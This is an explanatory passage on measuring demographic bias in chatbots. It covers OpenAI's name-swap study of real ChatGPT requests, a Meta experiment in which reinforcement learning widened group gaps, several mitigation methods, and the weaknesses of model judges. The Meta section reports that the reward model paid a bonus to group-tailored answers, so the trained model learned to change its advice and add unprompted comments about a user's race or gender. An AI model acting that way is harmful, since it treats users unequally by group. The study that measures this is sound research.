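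Later studies also found unstable results. *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues, 2025) found that widely used methods rank the same models differently. *Unmasking Style Sensitivity* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) found that making a text more or less formal significantly changes bias scores. People write to chatbots with varying formality, so a test in one style may not represent ordinary use.

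### Names in real ChatGPT requests

Testers can avoid artificial prompts by using real requests. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study at OpenAI, used 1.1 million English requests that paying ChatGPT users had sent up to January 2024, with personal details removed. ChatGPT can remember a user's name, and at the time it had access to a name in about 15% of conversations. The researchers could therefore change only the stored name and leave the request untouched, which avoids the errors that come with editing text. They used only the first message of each conversation because a different reply might have changed what the user wrote next.

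GPT-4o then compared the two replies and chose one of three answers: giving the first reply to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, the reverse would be, or neither would. It rated every pair twice, once in each order. The prompt didn't include who had received which reply. In early trials it did, and GPT-4o labelled almost any difference as harmful, often even when the researchers reversed the groups.

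Some stereotyped pairs occur by chance. One request asked for five projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If ChatGPT chooses each meaning half the time whatever the name, a quarter of pairs will give education to the woman and engineering to the man, and another quarter will do the reverse. The researchers therefore subtract one rate from the other:

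$$\text{net rate} = P(\text{pair fits the stereotype}) - P(\text{pair reverses it}).$$

The net rate here is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. If women got education projects 60% of the time and men 40%, the net rate would be 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20. In the ECE case, ChatGPT responded differently to the names, but changing "5" to "some" in the request removed the difference.

Across random requests, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1%. It was highest for open-ended tasks, especially story writing, where it exceeded 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The other five models stayed below 1% on all 66 tasks that the researchers examined separately. Rates were generally lower for racial stereotypes. One exception was restaurant recommendations, where the model might suggest an Asian restaurant to a user with an Asian-sounding name. GPT-4o's ratings showed no significant differences between groups in the accuracy,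 clarity or general quality of GPT-4o mini's replies.

An overall rate can hide a problem in one task. Suppose 2% of requests ask for a story, 2% of story pairs show a stereotype, and no other replies do. The overall rate is then 0.04%, and a test on 1,000 random requests would have about a two-in-three chance of finding no cases. A test on 1,000 story requests would find about 20.

GPT-4o mini's rates were about twice as high when the name came from ChatGPT's memory as when it came from a profile the user had written. A test that puts the name somewhere else, such as in the request, could give a different rate.

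To check GPT-4o's ratings, Eloundou and colleagues asked people to judge replies to requests from public datasets. The average human rating correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.86 for gender, 0.75 for Asian-sounding versus White-sounding names, 0.67 for Black versus White, and 0.34 for Hispanic versus White. The low rates for racial stereotypes are therefore less certain than those for gender. The gender check used 50 pairs chosen to cover the full range of ratings, which tends to produce a higher correlation than a random sample, where nearly every pair scores close to zero.

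Like other swap tests, the method misses differences in how groups write and what they ask about. The requests are also private, so outside researchers can reuse the method but cannot reproduce the study.

### How training for helpfulness widened the gaps

Demir and colleagues at Meta studied how group differences change while a model learns to be helpful. In their October 2026 experiment, they trained a model on the pairs of requests they had labelled invariant, meaning that a change of race or gender should not change the advice or the tone.

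The researchers began with Qwen3-4B-Base, an open 4-billion-parameter model, and taught it to follow instructions using 10,000 prompts from conversations that never mention a person. The resulting model treated groups alike but wasn't very helpful. They then trained it with 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote 16 answers to each request, a reward model scored them, and training made the answers with above-average scores more likely.

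This ordinary training raised the helpfulness score but widened the differences between groups. The gap grew on DiscrimEval, a dataset of yes-or-no decisions about people. Yang and colleagues had found two Llama models no more sensitive to a change of group than to rewording on this dataset. Accuracy fell on multiple-choice questions that called for equal treatment. In open-ended answers, the model more often changed its advice or tone with the group, relied on stereotypes, or commented on the user's race or gender without being asked.

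Part of the cause was the reward model. Demir and colleagues gave it identical answers to the two requests in a pair. On average, it scored the same answer 0.24 points higher when the request mentioned a white person or a man than when it mentioned a Black person or a woman. This preference alone does no damage in training, because the method standardises each reward $r_i$ using the mean $\bar{r}$ and standard deviation *s* of the 16 answers to the same request:

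$$z_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}.$$

Adding 0.24 to every reward leaves $z_i$ unchanged. But the reward model also scored an answer higher, by about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender, when it was paired with the request the model had written it for. Training doesn't remove this bonus because it differs from answer to answer. Suppose a plain savings plan scores 5.0 for both users, while a plan that mentions Black-owned banks scores 5.2 for a Black user and 4.8 for a white one. The model will learn to mention those banks only to the Black user.

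Eloundou and colleagues found the opposite effect at OpenAI, where reinforcement learning made harmful gender stereotypes roughly 3 to 12 times rarer in four models. The two results can both be right, because Meta's starting model had just learned from conversations without people in them and had few group differences to begin with, while OpenAI's models had more. Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4o mini answered "What is 44:4" with a remark about adults and infants for a user named Melissa and one about chromosomes for a user named Anthony. Afterwards it told both that 44 divided by 4 equals 11.

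OpenAI's test changed a stored name and counted only harmful stereotypes, while Meta's requests often stated the group outright and its judges also marked down harmless but unnecessary comments about the group. Developers therefore can't assume that reinforcement learning will reduce or increase bias, so they should repeat the test after each stage of training.

### Equal choices, unequal answers

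Demir and colleagues also tried four ways to stop the gaps from growing. One of them, Response Matching, did well on tests with a fixed choice of answers and poorly on open-ended requests. It takes an answer of *n* tokens and compares the model's predictions for each next token under the two requests. If these predictions are $q_t$ and $q'_t$, training adds a penalty proportional to

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \text{JSD}(q_t, q'_t),$$

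the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between them.

In a multiple-choice test, the answer may be a single letter, so similar predictions for the next token mean similar answers. In a longer answer, the demographic group named in the prompt has more chances to affect the text. If there is a 0.5% chance at each token that the group leads the model to insert something it would otherwise leave out, this affects 0.5% of one-token answers but 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or 78%, of 300-token answers.

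Such insertions barely change the penalty because it is averaged over the whole answer, and most tokens are the same for both groups. The penalty also compares the two requests given the same answer so far. Once an answer contains a heading about gender inclusion, a paragraph on the topic is likely to follow under either request, so that paragraph adds little to the penalty.

One pair of prompts was about the role of a male or female change management executive, a manager who guides a company through reorganisation. Both answers began with a section on strategic leadership. The second section of the answer about the man covered training staff and dealing with resistance, while the second section of the answer about the woman was about being a "Gender Expertise & Inclusion Champion". The answer about the woman also credited women with better listening skills and stronger empathy. The average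 divergence between next-token predictions was only 0.007 for this pair, but the judges gave one of the answers 27 points out of 100.

A second method averaged an answer's rewards under both requests, after swapping the demographic words in the answer. This doesn't require the two rewards to be equal, so an answer with rewards of 10 and 2 (an average of 6) beats one with 5 and 5. The method reduced stereotypes, but the model began adding paragraphs about the user's group.

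The most successful method works somewhat like FairPair. Let *x* be the request about a woman, *y* an answer to it, and *y′* an answer to the matching request about a man. A set of rules, *τ*, changes the gendered words in *y′* so that it is about a woman too. If *r* is the reward, training penalises the square of

$$\operatorname{mean} r(x, y) - \operatorname{mean} r(x, \tau(y')),$$

and does the same for the request about a man. Both sets of answers now refer to a woman and respond to the same request, so a general preference for one group's requests cancels out. This method produced the best open-ended answers and kept most of the gain in helpfulness, though the model still sometimes commented on the group unprompted.

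None of the four methods fully prevented the gaps from growing. When Demir and colleagues added to the training data requests for which the group was relevant, the model trained with the most successful method still gave better open-ended answers than the model trained the ordinary way, but its DiscrimEval gap was just as large. A fixed-choice test can therefore miss an improvement as well as a problem.

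A fixed-choice test can also miss the damage from ordinary training. BBQ, a widely used multiple-choice test of stereotypes, showed less bias after training than before, while open-ended answers got worse on every criterion. The other two fixed-choice tests detected the change, so tests in this format can still be useful.

These results come from one small model, one reward model and two comparisons between groups. Larger models may respond differently to the same training.

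### The limits of models as judges

The ranking of the methods on open-ended answers depends on three language model judges: Muse Glimmer 30B, Qwen3.8 27B and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Each judge rated one answer at a time from 0 to 4 on four criteria: whether the advice would stay the same for the other group, whether the answer assumed the same ability, whether the tone was neutral, and whether the answer avoided needless comments about the group. Demir and colleagues took the median of the three scores.

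The judges never saw the answer to the other request and had to imagine it, so they could easily miss a difference that is visible only when the two answers are side by side, such as unequal salary advice.

Meta's judges also knew which group each request mentioned. That knowledge made OpenAI's rater oversensitive in the early trials, and it could have affected Meta's judges in the same way. If so, their scores may be too low overall, but the comparison between training methods would be less affected because the same judges scored them all.

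All three judges gave the same mark in 81% of ratings on invariant requests, but much of this agreement could be due to chance because most answers scored close to the maximum. If two judges each gave the top mark to a random 90% of answers and the next mark to the rest, they would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 for perfect agreement, averaged only 0.26 between pairs of judges. Averaging over many answers reduces random errors in the marks, but not errors that all three judges share. Ratings from people, like those OpenAI collected, would help reveal such errors.

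### What a pass or a failure predicts

Swap tests predict behaviour most reliably when they closely resemble ordinary use. A toxicity classifier on a website reads a text and returns a score, just as it does in a swap test, so the prediction depends mainly on whether the test sentences resemble real comments, and often they don't. In the disability test by Venkit and colleagues, one classifier showed a much larger toxicity gap in sentences based on social media posts than in templates.

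For a chatbot, passing the test mainly puts an upper limit on how often the problem occurs with similar requests. If a tester finds no harmful differences in *n* independent pairs drawn at random from one task, the true rate for that task is probably below about 3/*n*. With 300 pairs, that limit is 1%, which is too high to rule out most of the rates in the ChatGPT study. The limit doesn't apply to other tasks, and Bouchard's results for LangFair also varied widely between sets of prompts.

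A failure that exceeds random variation and the effect of rewording shows that the group mentioned affects the model's output in at least one setting. This is a good reason to test the intended use, but it doesn't show how often users will encounter the problem. A model that favours one group in forced choices, for instance, may still give both groups the same career advice. A lower score on a short test is also weak grounds for choosing one model over another, because rankings often change with the task.

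A developer can predict ordinary behaviour better by testing a sample of real requests, grouped by task, generating several replies to each version of a request, and having people check some of the ratings. Companies can use their own records with users' permission, and researchers can use public collections such as WildChat. The test covers only the first reply unless the tester also simulates the rest of the conversation. A small difference in the first reply could lead the user to ask different questions.
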